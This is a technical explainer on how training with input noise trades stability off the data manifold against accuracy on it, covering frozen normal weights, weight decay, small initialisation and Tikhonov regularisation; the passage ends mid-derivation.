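# Adding noise to training data: stability off the data and accuracy on it

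## Learned functions on and off the training data

Adding noise to training data means randomly perturbing the example inputs while leaving their labels unchanged. One reason to do this is to make the model more stable on inputs unlike its training examples, where a small change in the input may greatly change the output. Noise can reduce this sensitivity, but it can also make the model less accurate on inputs that resemble the training data. Which effect is larger depends on the shape of the data and the directions of the noise. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) analyses both effects, mainly for data that lies in a flat slice of the space of possible inputs.

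### Fitting a function to examples

A model of this kind is a function f that takes a list of numbers and returns a number. *Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a review for physicists, uses the example of a particle detector. The input is the energy that each sensor recorded, and the label is 0 for an electron and 1 for a proton. Nobody can write down the right function, so the physicist starts from a flexible family of functions, such as a neural network, whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and training sets their values.

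Picking them requires a score. Squared loss is the squared difference between the model's output and the label, and the training loss is the average squared loss over all the examples. Gradient descent lowers that average step by step. It computes how steeply the training loss rises with each parameter, moves every parameter a little way downhill, and repeats:

new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × slope of the training loss in that parameter

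If one input has several different labels, the function with the lowest expected squared loss returns their average. Adding noise to the training data can give the same input different labels.

A flexible model can fit its training examples closely and still do badly on new ones. A fair test therefore measures its *in-distribution error*, which is its error on new clean (noise-free) inputs drawn from the training distribution. Regularisation methods accept a slightly worse fit to the training data in exchange for steadier behaviour. A common one adds a multiple of the sum of squared parameters to the training loss, so that gradient descent also shrinks the parameters towards zero. Input noise also acts as a penalty, but on the slope of the function.

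### Data that fills little of its space

A greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 4,096 numbers, or a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. This space of all inputs the model accepts is called the *ambient space*, and its dimension is D. Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, study images of this size that show a single shape, such as a heart, varying only in scale, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position. These four numbers determine all 4,096 pixels, so the images lie on a four-dimensional set inside the ambient space. Almost every other point in that space is an image that doesn't show a heart.

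The dimension is low here by construction. For photographs, nobody has a list of the factors, so the claim that they also lie on or near a set of much lower dimension is a hypothesis, called the *manifold hypothesis*. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024) collect the arguments for it in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*. One is that drawing pixels at random will in practice never produce a natural image, while slightly deforming a natural image can produce another. Another is that models can learn from images at all. The number of examples needed to learn a distribution generally grows exponentially with its dimension, so learning should be hopeless if images varied in every pixel direction.

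Measurements also suggest that images vary in far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated dimension from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. Their estimates were between 26 and 43 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 pixel values each, and between 7 and 13 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. They also tried the method on artificial images generated from ten free numbers, and the estimates settled near ten.

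The exact figures are unreliable. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) includes a test on photographs of a face sculpture that are widely thought to have three degrees of freedom, two for the camera and one for the light. Eight estimators gave values from 3.49 to 25.71. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, found that common estimators, including the kind that Pope and colleagues used, greatly underestimate the dimension when it is high. But even if the ImageNet estimate were a hundred times too low, the photographs would vary in only about 4,300 directions, leaving more than 146,000 in which they don't vary.

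The manifold hypothesis claims more than that data is low-dimensional. A manifold has the same dimension everywhere and never branches, and Jones and Lanners (2026), in *Computing Diffusion Geometry*, argue that most real data violates both conditions while remaining low-dimensional. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) supports the view that image collections consist of separate pieces, roughly one per class, with different dimensions. The case for manifolds is weaker still for language. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) tests the lists of numbers that language models use to represent pieces of words, called tokens, and rejects the hypothesis at many individual tokens in models such as Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. Most of the reasoning about noise needs only a weaker part of the hypothesis, that around a typical example there are many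 directions in which clean data hardly varies.

A sheet of paper hanging in a room illustrates the geometry. The room is the ambient space, with dimension D = 3. The paper is the *data manifold*, the lower-dimensional set on or near which the data lies, with dimension d = 2. At any point on the paper, a direction along the sheet is *tangential*, and a direction at right angles to it is *normal*. The number of independent normal directions is the *codimension*, D − d, which is 1 for the paper. A taut thread in the same room has codimension 2, because two independent directions are at right angles to it. If the sheet curls, it is still two-dimensional, but its normal direction is no longer the same everywhere.

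For the pictures of the heart, the codimension is 4,092. A tangential step is a coordinated change in many pixels, such as sliding the whole heart to the left, while a change to one pixel alone leads almost entirely off the manifold. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues that high codimension is a main reason they are so easy to find, since each extra normal direction is another in which a model can go wrong close to its data.

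### How inputs leave the manifold

A model's behaviour off the data manifold matters because sensor noise alone makes it unlikely that a model in use will receive only inputs on the manifold. If a camera adds independent random error of equal size to every pixel, the part of the error tangent to the manifold accounts, on average, for a fraction d/D of the error's squared length. For the heart pictures this is 4/4,096, or about a tenth of one per cent, so almost all of the noise moves the image off the manifold.

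Other disturbances have more structure. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests models on satellite images with simulated cloud, shadow, blur from platform motion, and electronic detector noise. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) adds damaged sensors and changes in light and weather, such as rain for a network trained only on sunny days. Such a mismatch between the training data and the data in use is called a *distribution shift*. A shift can move inputs off the manifold, but it can also move them along it to a region with few training examples. Flattening the function in the normal directions does not help with movement along the manifold.

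A model's own errors can also take it off the training data. In imitation learning, a robot's control policy learns from a person's demonstrations, which cover only the situations that person encountered. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a misaligned grasp, a small error that can produce an observation unlike any in training. The policy may then make another error, compounding the first, as *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes. One standard remedy is to ask the expert for the correct action in the situations the policy reached. If no expert is available, someone has to assume what the correct action off the training data would be.

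### The right answer off the manifold

The usual assumption is that an off-manifold input deserves the label of the nearest point on the manifold. Write z for a point of the ambient space, P(z) for the point of the data manifold nearest to it, and g for the function that gives the true label of every point on the manifold. The assumed right answer at z is then

ḡ(z) = g(P(z)).

This function is the *constant normal extension* of g. It gives each point off the manifold the label of the nearest point on it, so labels stay constant along the normal directions. The definition requires the nearest point to be unique. This is always true for a flat sheet, but the centre of a circle is equally far from every point on the circle. The *reach* is the largest distance from the manifold within which every point has a unique nearest point on it. For a circle, the reach equals the radius.

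Cloninger and Klock (2020), in *A deep network construction that adapts to intrinsic dimensionality beyond the domain*, defend the assumption by treating a real observation as a clean data point plus noise that has pushed it off the manifold. The nearest point on the manifold is then a reasonable reconstruction of the clean original, and the original's label is the one to report. For example, a photograph of a cat should still be labelled "cat" when sensor noise adds speckles to the image.

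The defence fails when the move off the manifold is a real change in the world. Climate emulators, which are models trained to imitate computationally intensive physical simulations, are an example. Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024) report in *ACE2-SOM* that earlier emulators of their type had learned only from the present and recent climate. If an emulator takes carbon dioxide concentration as an input, but all its training examples come from simulations at 363 parts per million, the baseline in Clark and colleagues' runs, then carbon dioxide is a normal direction, because the clean data never varies in it. Under the constant normal extension, the planet would be no warmer at four times that concentration. An emulator with perfect stability in this direction would be badly wrong, and adding noise to the carbon dioxide input during training while keeping the labels would push it towards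 that error. Clark and colleagues instead trained on simulations at one, two and four times the baseline, and their emulator also reproduced the settled climate at three times the baseline, a level absent from its training.

Small changes to an image can also change its correct label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. They also examined a digit classifier that was proven to keep its original, correct answer on 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. On images that the researchers had altered by hand within that limit, the classifier agreed with human labellers only 12% of the time, because it kept its original answer after the digit had changed.

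The altered 3 refutes the rule that input noise applies, which is that a perturbed input keeps the label of the image it came from. It may not refute the nearest-point rule, because the nearest clean image could now be a 5. The two rules agree when the perturbation is perpendicular to the data manifold and shorter than the manifold's reach.

### Splitting the error in two

Where the assumption holds, the model's error at an off-manifold point z is |f(z) − ḡ(z)|. To see where it comes from, subtract and add the model's output at the nearest point, f(P(z)), and replace ḡ(z) by its definition:

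f(z) − ḡ(z) = [f(z) − f(P(z))] + [f(P(z)) − g(P(z))]

The triangle inequality states that the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, so

|f(z) − ḡ(z)| ≤ |f(z) − f(P(z))| + |f(P(z)) − g(P(z))|.

The *stability error*, |f(z) − f(P(z))|, is how much the output changes when the input moves off the manifold from P(z) to z. The other part of the total error is the error at P(z), the nearest clean point. The in-distribution error is the average of this on-manifold error over the training distribution. If the output is 5.0 at z and 4.2 at P(z), and the true label is 4.0, the total error of 1.0 is the sum of a stability error of 0.8 and an on-manifold error of 0.2. If the true label were 4.4, the two errors would partly cancel and the total would be 0.6, so their sum is only an upper bound on the total error.

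A test on clean data, however large, measures only the error on the manifold. The stability error compares two outputs of the same model, so measuring it requires no labels. A low stability error is desirable only where the constant normal extension is correct.

He and colleagues concentrate on the stability error and bound it by the steepest slope of f in the normal directions between P(z) and z, multiplied by the distance between the two points. Doubling that distance can double the error, but there is no error if f is flat in those directions. Their experiments report the squared change in output, averaged over many inputs. With squares, the split needs a factor of two on the right-hand side, since (a + b)² can be as large as 2a² + 2b². He and colleagues omit this factor in one passage, which does not change the rates they derive.

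### A linear model on flat data

The simplest setting in which both errors appear is the one with which He and colleagues begin, a linear model on a flat data manifold through the origin. Turn the axes so that the first d coordinates, x, run along the manifold and the other D − d coordinates, y, are normal to it. The model is

f(x, y) = w_x·x + w_y·y,

where w_x and w_y are lists of parameters, or weights, and the dot means "multiply matching entries and add up". All clean data sits at y = 0, and the true label g(x) depends on x alone.

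The point of the manifold nearest to (x, y) is (x, 0), so the constant normal extension is ḡ(x, y) = g(x). The error on the manifold, |w_x·x − g(x)|, involves only the weights w_x. The stability error, |w_y·y|, involves only w_y and is at most the length of w_y times the length of y. For example, if there is one normal coordinate and w_y = 3, moving an input 0.1 off the manifold changes the output by 0.3, however well w_x fits the data. Stability is best when w_y = 0, but clean data doesn't determine w_y, because y = 0 in every clean example.

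## What training leaves undetermined where there is no data

In the linear model f(x, y) = w_x·x + w_y·y, training on clean data leaves the normal weights w_y exactly where they started. Write r_i for the model's output on example i minus the label. If the training loss is half the average of the squared errors (the half only removes a factor of two), its slopes are

slope in w_x = average of r_i x_i

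slope in w_y = average of r_i y_i.

Because every y_i is 0, the slope of the loss with respect to w_y is zero however large the errors are. The trained model therefore keeps its initial w_y, as He and colleagues point out.

Suppose the data consists of the point (1, 0) with label 2 and the point (2, 0) with label 4, and the weights start at w_x = 0.5 and w_y = 3. Training moves w_x to 2 and leaves w_y at 3. The model is now exact on the line y = 0, but at (1, 0.1) it returns 2.3, where the constant normal extension gives 2. More examples on the same line would not change w_y. The same problem occurs when the manifold doesn't run along a coordinate axis, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is always a weighted sum of the inputs, so every gradient step stays in the subspace that the inputs span.

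The harm this does depends on the initial weights, which are usually random. If each weight has variance 1/D, a common choice, the length of w_y is about √((D − d)/D), which is nearly 1 when the data has few dimensions. For the heart pictures, with D = 4,096, sensor noise of length 1 typically changes the output by about 1/64, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to w_y. An adversary who knows the weights can add a perturbation of the same length along w_y, which changes the output by about 1, so tests with random noise greatly underestimate the possible harm.

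### Frozen weights in ReLU networks

A neural network passes its input through several layers. In a ReLU network, each unit, or neuron, in the first layer computes

max(0, u·x + v·y + b),

where u holds its tangential weights, v its normal weights, and b is a constant called the bias. The later layers combine these outputs in the same manner. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss in v is some number multiplied by y, and for clean data that is again zero. He and colleagues prove that the first layer's normal weights never move, at any depth, whether gradient descent uses all the examples at each step or a random batch.

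The later layers do train, but y reaches them only through the products v·y, which are zero for every training example. Off the manifold these products become non-zero, and the later layers haven't learned to cancel them. Narrowing a later layer to make it discard irrelevant information doesn't solve this, because clean data contains no information about what to discard.

To bound the resulting stability error, He and colleagues follow each neuron separately. Moving the input from (x, 0) to (x, y) shifts the sum inside neuron i by s_i = v_i·y. Where the neuron is active, meaning that its sum is positive, the shift passes straight through. There is also a strip of inputs, of width |s_i|/‖u_i‖, in which the shift switches the neuron on or off. For a network with one hidden layer and output weights c_i, their bound on the squared change in output, integrated over a cube of tangential inputs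 x, simplifies to

sum over neurons of c_i² [ A_i s_i² + C|s_i|³ / (3‖u_i‖) ].

Here A_i is the volume of the part of the cube where neuron i is active, and C is the area of the cube's largest flat cross-section. The right-hand side of the printed bound should also be multiplied by the number of neurons, because the square of a sum of n terms can be as large as n times the sum of their squares. This correction weakens the bound for wide networks but doesn't change how it depends on y or the initial weights.

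For small displacements the first term dominates, so doubling either the displacement or the initial normal weights quadruples the bound. In a deeper network, each additional layer multiplies the bound by the square of the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector. Training thus affects the stability error only by changing how strongly the network amplifies a signal it never trained on. With random initial weights, the bound also grows with their variance and the codimension.

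He and colleagues tested the scaling on networks with three tangential and two normal inputs, trained on 5,000 clean examples of a sum of three sine waves. They set all the normal weights to one chosen value. The squared change in output grew with the squares of that value and of the size of the displacement, as the bound predicts. They say the bound is far from sharp, so it is a better guide to these rates than to the size of the error in a particular network.

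They also ran a test on MNIST, using a classifier with 98.14% test accuracy. They found the direction in pixel space along which the images vary least, a unit vector n, and treated the other 783 directions as the data manifold. They then added a multiple of n nᵀ to the first layer's weights, which affects the layer's response only to movement along n. For an image of a 2, the output for the digit 2 stayed the same however large the multiple was, and changed only when they also moved the image along n.

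A high test score is thus compatible with any value of these weights. But the test covers only one direction, n, and the variance along it was effectively zero, about 5 × 10¹⁶ times smaller than along the direction of greatest variance. Most directions in real images are less clear-cut. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, calculated that 86 directions hold 90% of MNIST's variance and 153 hold 95%, which leaves 5% for all the others. Along directions with small but nonzero variance, training does change the weights, but slowly.

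### Depth can shrink or enlarge the normal slope

A deep linear network multiplies its input by L weight matrices in turn, with no ReLU between them. The result is still a linear function with slopes w_x and w_y, but w_y can now change during training on clean data. The normal weights in the first matrix stay frozen, but training changes the later matrices that multiply them.

He and colleagues study this for very small gradient steps and layers that start out balanced, which roughly means equal in size. Write w for w_x and w_y together, and ∇J for the slope of the loss in w_x. Then

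rate of change of w_y = −(L − 1) ‖w‖^(−2/L) (w_x·∇J) w_y.

The right-hand side is a multiple of w_y, so training changes the length of w_y but not its direction. With a single layer the rate is zero, as before. Combining this equation with the matching one for w_x shows that the length of w_y stays proportional to ‖w‖^(1 − 1/L). The exponent is 1 − 1/L because each of the L balanced layers contributes a factor of ‖w‖^(1/L), and only the L − 1 layers after the first can rescale the frozen weights.

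Consider an example with one tangential and one normal coordinate, where the true slope along the data is 1. If the network starts with a tangential slope of 4 and a normal slope of 0.1, training reduces the tangential slope and the normal slope falls with it, to 0.05 with two layers and 0.025 with a hundred. If the true slope is 4 and the tangential slope starts at 1, the normal slope rises from 0.1 to 0.2 with two layers and to 0.39 with a hundred.

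For data with more tangential directions, He and colleagues prove that the normal slope shrinks from some starting regions and grows from others, provided that the weights don't cross the boundary between these regions during training. Depth therefore doesn't reliably stabilise a network. It makes the normal slope steeper when the weights start small and training has to enlarge them, as is usually the case.

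### Small perturbations that change the answer

The stability bounds of He and colleagues are upper limits, so they leave open whether trained ReLU networks really are unstable off the manifold. Melamed and colleagues prove a lower limit for a network with one hidden layer of m neurons that separates two classes, labelled −1 and +1. The data lies on a flat subspace, the initial first-layer weights have variance 1/D, and the output weights are fixed at plus or minus 1/√m. At a point on the subspace where k neurons are active, the slope of the output in the normal directions is, with high probability, at least

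√( (k/m) · (D − d) / (2D) ).

If half the neurons are active and almost all directions are normal, this is about 0.5. The proof relies on the frozen weights. Clean data never involves the normal weights, so they don't affect which neurons become active on the manifold. The normal slope is therefore a sum of k independent random vectors, which are very unlikely to cancel.

A steep slope at one point doesn't guarantee that a small step will change the predicted class, because neurons can switch on or off along the way. Melamed and colleagues therefore construct a perturbation that avoids the difficulty. They add up the normal weights of all the neurons with negative output weights and subtract those of all the neurons with positive ones. Moving an input of the positive class in this direction strengthens the active negative neurons and never strengthens the positive ones. The same direction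 works for every point on the subspace, with the sign reversed for the other class. The length needed to change the predicted class is at most

8√2 · |f| · (m/k′) · √(D / (D − d)),

where f is the network's output at the point and k′ counts the active neurons that favour the opposite class.

The length of a typical image grows with √D, where D is the dimension of the ambient space, while the classifier's outputs for the training points closest to the decision boundary stay small. The logistic loss is almost flat once the classifier is confident, so training effectively stops before those outputs exceed roughly (log D)². When D is large enough, a perturbation that is tiny relative to the image can therefore change its class.

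At realistic sizes, the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. The theorem requires a codimension of at least 32(m − 1) log(m²D), which limits the network to ten hidden neurons for the heart pictures. If a quarter of the neurons are active and favour the opposite class, the bound on the perturbation is about 45 times the output, while an image of 4,096 pixels with values between 0 and 1 has a length of at most 64. Melamed and colleagues call the codimension requirement a limitation of their proof technique, and they found close decision boundaries in experiments on networks outside the theorem's conditions.

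Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, reach a compatible result for networks with one hidden layer. They find that the gap between the ambient dimension D and the intrinsic dimension d does not affect error on clean data but makes the network more vulnerable to perturbations off the manifold. This cannot explain all adversarial examples, since some lie on the manifold, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes in its review of earlier experiments.

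### Many functions fit the same data

Gradient descent causes the frozen weights, but the underlying ambiguity exists for any training method. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proves that a smooth function on a manifold can be extended to the whole ambient space with almost any choice of normal slopes. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem in terms of a correction term r. For any field of normal slopes on the manifold that is the gradient of some function, there is an r that equals zero everywhere on the manifold and has exactly those slopes there. Adding r to a model leaves its outputs on clean data, including test data, unchanged but can change its stability error arbitrarily.

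Anders and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that scores loan applicants. Its classifier computes 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, and an auditor could see from the slopes that it discriminates heavily. The bank then adds taxes paid as a third input. If everyone pays exactly 40% of their income, then 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, and the bank can add a thousand times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The slopes become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, so the decision appears to rest on finances. The new classifier is also extremely unstable, because an error of 0.001 (in the model's units) in an applicant's recorded taxes changes their score by 1, which is more than the weight on gender.

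The theorem proves only that such functions exist. Ordinary training might still favour some normal slopes over others, and Mackey and colleagues argue that it does, because of the network's limited capacity, explicit regularisation, and the training process's own bias toward certain solutions.

Their evidence comes from language models, where they study the manifold of internal activations instead of that of inputs. They examine the J-lens, which uses the average slope between an intermediate layer and the last one to translate the intermediate activations into words. Keeping only the tangential part of the slopes made the J-lens work much worse on the three models they tested, from the Qwen, OLMo and LLaMA families. The normal part must therefore contain information about what the model has learned, which would be surprising if the normal part were leftover randomness.

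Someone can also alter this part on purpose. A small trained adjustment to a LLaMA model made the J-lens rank "toaster" first where "banana" belonged, and "banana" fell to 83rd place. The model's most likely continuation of the sentence stayed the same.

These findings are compatible with the frozen weights. A first-layer weight stays frozen only if its direction is normal to the data at every training point, which is possible when the data is flat. On a circle in a plane, the direction that is normal at one point is tangential a quarter of the way round, so the data trains every weight. The labels still don't fix the slope off the circle, but that slope now depends on what the network learned elsewhere on the circle as well as on its initial weights. The activations in a language model are probably more like the circle than a flat subspace.

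### Weight decay

One remedy that needs no noise is the penalty on the sum of squared parameters, known as weight decay. Clean data exerts no pull on the normal weights, so the penalty is the only thing that moves them. If η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, each step multiplies them by 1 − ηλ, and after t steps

normal weights = (1 − ηλ)^t × initial normal weights.

*Novelty geometry, plasticity locus, and interference in hierarchical neural networks* (2026) proves that this holds exactly for the first layer, for any loss function and even with a nonlinear network on top. When η and λ are both 0.01, the normal weights halve about every 6,900 steps. Melamed and colleagues show that in their setting the upper bound on the normal slope shrinks by the same factor.

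Many networks are trained with AdamW, which combines weight decay with a separate step size for each parameter. These separate step sizes can move an update partly outside the subspace that contains the gradients. *Subspace Networks* (2025) bounds this deviation and concludes that the components of the weights outside the subspace still decay toward zero over time.

The cost arises because the penalty also acts on the weights that the data needs. In the linear model, suppose that the input coordinates are uncorrelated and that one of them has an average square of v. If the penalty is half of λ times the squared weights, training with it retains a fraction

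v / (v + λ)

of the weight that fits the data best. With λ = 0.01, a coordinate with v = 1 keeps 99% of its weight, and a normal coordinate, with v = 0, keeps nothing. A coordinate with v = 0.001 keeps only 9%, which is harmful if the label really depends on it. Weight decay thus works best when there is a wide gap between the variance of the useful directions and that of the empty ones.

He and colleagues measured the trade-off on their sum of sine waves. Stronger decay lowered the stability error but raised both the training loss and the test loss. They computed the training loss on clean examples, so its rise is evidence that the network became less accurate on the manifold. For the test loss, they displaced the inputs in each normal coordinate by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.5, so it measures the total error off the manifold. Its rise means that the poorer fit added more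 error than the greater stability removed, even on displaced inputs, where stability should help.

The paper suggests in one sentence that weight decay may make a classifier less reliable on nearly flat data. If this claim is about stability, it conflicts with the paper's proof that the normal weights decay to zero and with the measured fall in the stability error.

The experiment also shows that the decay can be slow. With the 10,000 steps and falling learning rate that He and colleagues give for their networks, the penalty alone would shrink the normal weights to about 60% of their initial size at λ = 0.005 and 36% at λ = 0.01. Longer training at the same λ would have shrunk them further.

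A network whose normal weights shrink may not still fit its data. In *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Laus, Parkinson and colleagues (2025) prove that, for deep linear networks, gradient descent with weight decay shrinks these weights and keeps the fit. Their networks learn to reconstruct signals that lie on an unknown flat subspace, using fewer measurements than the signal has dimensions. In the first phase of training, the error on the data falls quickly to a level set by λ. In the second, which lasts on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps, that error stays small while the network's response to inputs off the subspace fades. The proof requires sufficiently wide layers but works with the usual random initial weights.

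Laus and colleagues also compare how networks trained with and without weight decay handle noisy measurements. In one of their experiments, each input is 100 measurements of a signal with 200 entries, and the signals lie in a five-dimensional subspace. For these sizes, and leaving aside constant factors, their theory gives a reconstruction error of about 2.2 times the noise's standard deviation with weight decay, and at least 11.5 times without it if the network fits its training data closely. The first figure is the square root of five, because only noise along the five data dimensions affects the reconstruction.

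In the experiments, suppressing the response off the subspace came with an error on the training data of roughly ten times λ, relative to the size of the signals. Deeper networks were clearly better at suppressing this response, which the theorem doesn't explain. The theorem also gives no useful guarantee for data that varies slightly in many directions, as real images do.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) provides a parallel outside this geometric setting. It trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to classify sequences of symbols, using training data that several rules could fit. Without weight decay, 18 of 30 one-layer models learned a rule that was about 55% accurate on sequences unlike the training data. With weight decay, every one-layer model learned the same alternative rule. These sequences differ from the training data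 by a change of distribution, not a step in a normal direction, but here too weight decay removed features that the training data did not require.

### Smaller initial weights

Training leaves the normal weights at their initial values, so starting them closer to zero is an even more direct remedy. Melamed and colleagues prove that the normal slope is at most proportional to the standard deviation of the initial weights. Reducing that standard deviation from the usual 1/√D to 1/(√2·D) limits the slope to 1/√D. A perturbation would then have to be about as long as the image to change the output substantially.

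They divided the initial first-layer weights of a three-layer network by increasing factors, then searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the network's classification of each of 200 points. One dataset lay on a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space, and the other was MNIST, reduced to its 32 main directions. Smaller initial weights made the network more robust to perturbations off the subspace and to perturbations in any direction. They made almost no difference for perturbations within the subspace, as expected if the remedy affects only the weight components normal to it.

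Shrinking every layer is less effective than shrinking only the first. In the balanced linear networks of He and colleagues, if the tangential and normal slopes both start at 0.01 and the true tangential slope is 1, a single-layer model ends with a normal slope of 0.01. By the law for deep linear networks, the normal slope ends at 0.08 with two layers and 0.51 with ten. It increases with depth because the later layers grow to fit the data and enlarge the frozen weights.

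Small weights also slow training in deep linear networks. He et al. prove that if w starts with length ε in a network with L layers, the time it takes to move a distance of ε/2 is at least proportional to ε^(2/L − 1). Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies this lower bound by about 6 for ten layers but doesn't change it for two.

Weight decay and small initial weights both favour a function that is flat in the normal directions, even when there are no examples there. Adding input noise in those directions makes y non-zero, so the data itself starts to determine w_y if there are enough examples.

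## Input noise as a penalty on the slope of the function

For a linear model, a few lines of algebra give the exact effect of input noise. Let f(z) = w·z + b, where z = (x, y) is the whole input, and write t for its label. Training adds to z a random vector ε whose coordinates are independent, with mean zero and variance σ² each. Such noise is *isotropic*, meaning equally large in every direction. It changes the output by w·ε, so the loss becomes

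(f(z) − t + w·ε)² = (f(z) − t)² + 2(f(z) − t)(w·ε) + (w·ε)².

On average over the noise, the middle term is zero and the last one is σ²‖w‖²:

expected loss = (f(z) − t)² + σ²‖w‖².

This is ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the squared weights, and the equivalence holds for noise of any size. The penalty differs from ordinary weight decay only in leaving out the bias b, as Bishop (1995) notes in *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*.

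In the earlier example, with the points (1, 0) labeled 2 and (2, 0) labeled 4, clean training left w_y at 3. With noise of σ = 0.5, the expected loss is lowest at w_y = 0 and w_x = 1.82. The noise removes the normal weight, w_y, and shrinks the useful one, w_x, by 9%, exactly as weight decay with λ = σ² would. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) describes the same effect as a change in the data, in which isotropic noise adds σ² to the variance of the inputs in every direction, so that no direction has zero variance.

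### The expansion for a general function

A neural network isn't linear, but close to any point a smooth function is nearly so. Its Taylor expansion is

f(z + ε) = f(z) + ∇f·ε + ½ εᵀHε + higher-order terms.

Here ∇f is the gradient, the list of slopes of f in each coordinate, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, or Hessian. Subtract the label, square, and keep only the terms with at most two factors of ε:

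(f − t)² + 2(f − t)(∇f·ε) + (∇f·ε)² + (f − t) εᵀHε.

The second term averages to zero. In the other two, products of different noise coordinates average to zero and the square of each coordinate averages to σ². For Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve, the result is

expected loss = (f − t)² + σ²[ ‖∇f‖² + (f − t)Δf ] + terms of order σ⁴,

where Δf, the Laplacian, is the sum of the second derivatives of f over all coordinates.

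As a check, let f(z) = z² in one dimension, with a training point at z = 1 whose label is 2. The slope is 2, the second derivative is 2 and f − t is −1, so the formula gives 1 + 2σ². The exact value is 1 + 2σ² + 3σ⁴. At σ = 0.1 these are 1.02 and 1.0203.

Reed and Marks (1999) give a shorter derivation in *Neural Smithing* that keeps only the linear part of f and leads directly to the slope penalty ‖∇f‖². But it omits the term (f − t)Δf, which is also multiplied by σ² and so can be just as large. The early literature disagreed about this term. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, credits Webb with the full expression and points out that Matsuoka's earlier analysis mishandled the second-order terms. The paper's formula has an extra factor of ½ on (f − t)Δf that is absent from Bishop's technical report of the same year.

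### Dropping the second-derivative term

Minimising the truncated formula directly is dangerous because (f − t)Δf, unlike the squared slope, can be negative. Suppose a function of one coordinate is 0.1 above the label at a training point, with zero slope and a second derivative of −1,000. For σ = 0.1 the formula gives 0.01 − 1 = −0.99, although the expected loss is an average of squares and can't be negative. If the function is a parabola, the real expected loss is about 74, because the omitted σ⁴ term is 75. An optimiser that used the formula would keep sharpening the peak. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011) warn in *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective* that the term can reward very large curvature if the predictions are too high or too low on average.

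Bishop's solution is to drop it. Without noise, the best function returns m(z), the average label at each input. Small noise shifts this best function by an amount of order σ². Averaged over the labels, the troublesome term is σ²(f − m)Δf, and since f − m is itself of order σ² at the minimum, the whole term is of order σ⁴. What remains is

(f − t)² + σ²‖∇f‖²,

which can't be negative. Penalties on squared derivatives are known as Tikhonov regularisers, hence the paper's title. Individual labels may be far from f, provided that their average at each input is close to it.

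The argument requires small noise, plenty of data and a model flexible enough to represent m. It applies only to the end of training, since f may be far from m early on. Bishop concludes that both versions of the loss have the same minimising function, but the argument does not prove this even under these conditions, because a term can be negligible at the minimum and still be steep enough there to move it. For example, if the inputs lie evenly along a line and the label is z², the best function under noise is z² + σ², but the slope penalty alone gives z² + 2σ². An (1996), in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, was more cautious and called the penalties from input noise "related to, but distinct from" those in regularisation.

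When the noise is small, the simplified penalty is still correct for the normal slopes that clean data leaves undetermined. If a function f fits every training label exactly, f − t is zero at the training points, so its expected loss is σ²‖∇f‖² plus terms of order σ⁴. Among such functions, small noise therefore favours those with the smallest slopes at the training points.

Rifai and colleagues compared input noise with an explicit slope penalty on MNIST, where a plain network misclassified 1.82% of the test images and one with weight decay 1.66%. Input noise reduced the error to 1.33% and the slope penalty reduced it to 1.31%, a difference of two images in 10,000. On USPS, a smaller collection of handwritten digits, both methods gave an error of 4.85%. The equivalence predicts such similar error rates, though they don't prove that the networks learned the same function. Combining the two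 methods reduced the error further, to 1.19% on MNIST and 4.6% on USPS.

One can also avoid the second-derivative term by comparing the model's output on a noisy input with its output on the clean input instead of with the label. The average square of the difference f(z + ε) − f(z) is σ²‖∇f‖² plus terms of order σ⁴. *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) uses a version of this loss, with the size of the difference instead of its square, to stabilise models of systems that change over time. A penalty applied near the training points does not limit slopes far from them, so the paper goes too far in concluding that the loss ultimately controls the network's Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope anywhere.

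### Slope of the function, curvature of the loss

Some papers describe Gaussian input noise as a curvature penalty. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, contrast it in this way with another kind of noise that they say penalises slopes. They expand the loss L instead of the function f, which gives

expected loss = L + (σ²/2) ΔL + higher-order terms.

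*PRISM* (2026) applies the same expansion to noise on a language model's token embeddings. This form holds for any smooth loss. For squared loss, applying the chain rule twice gives

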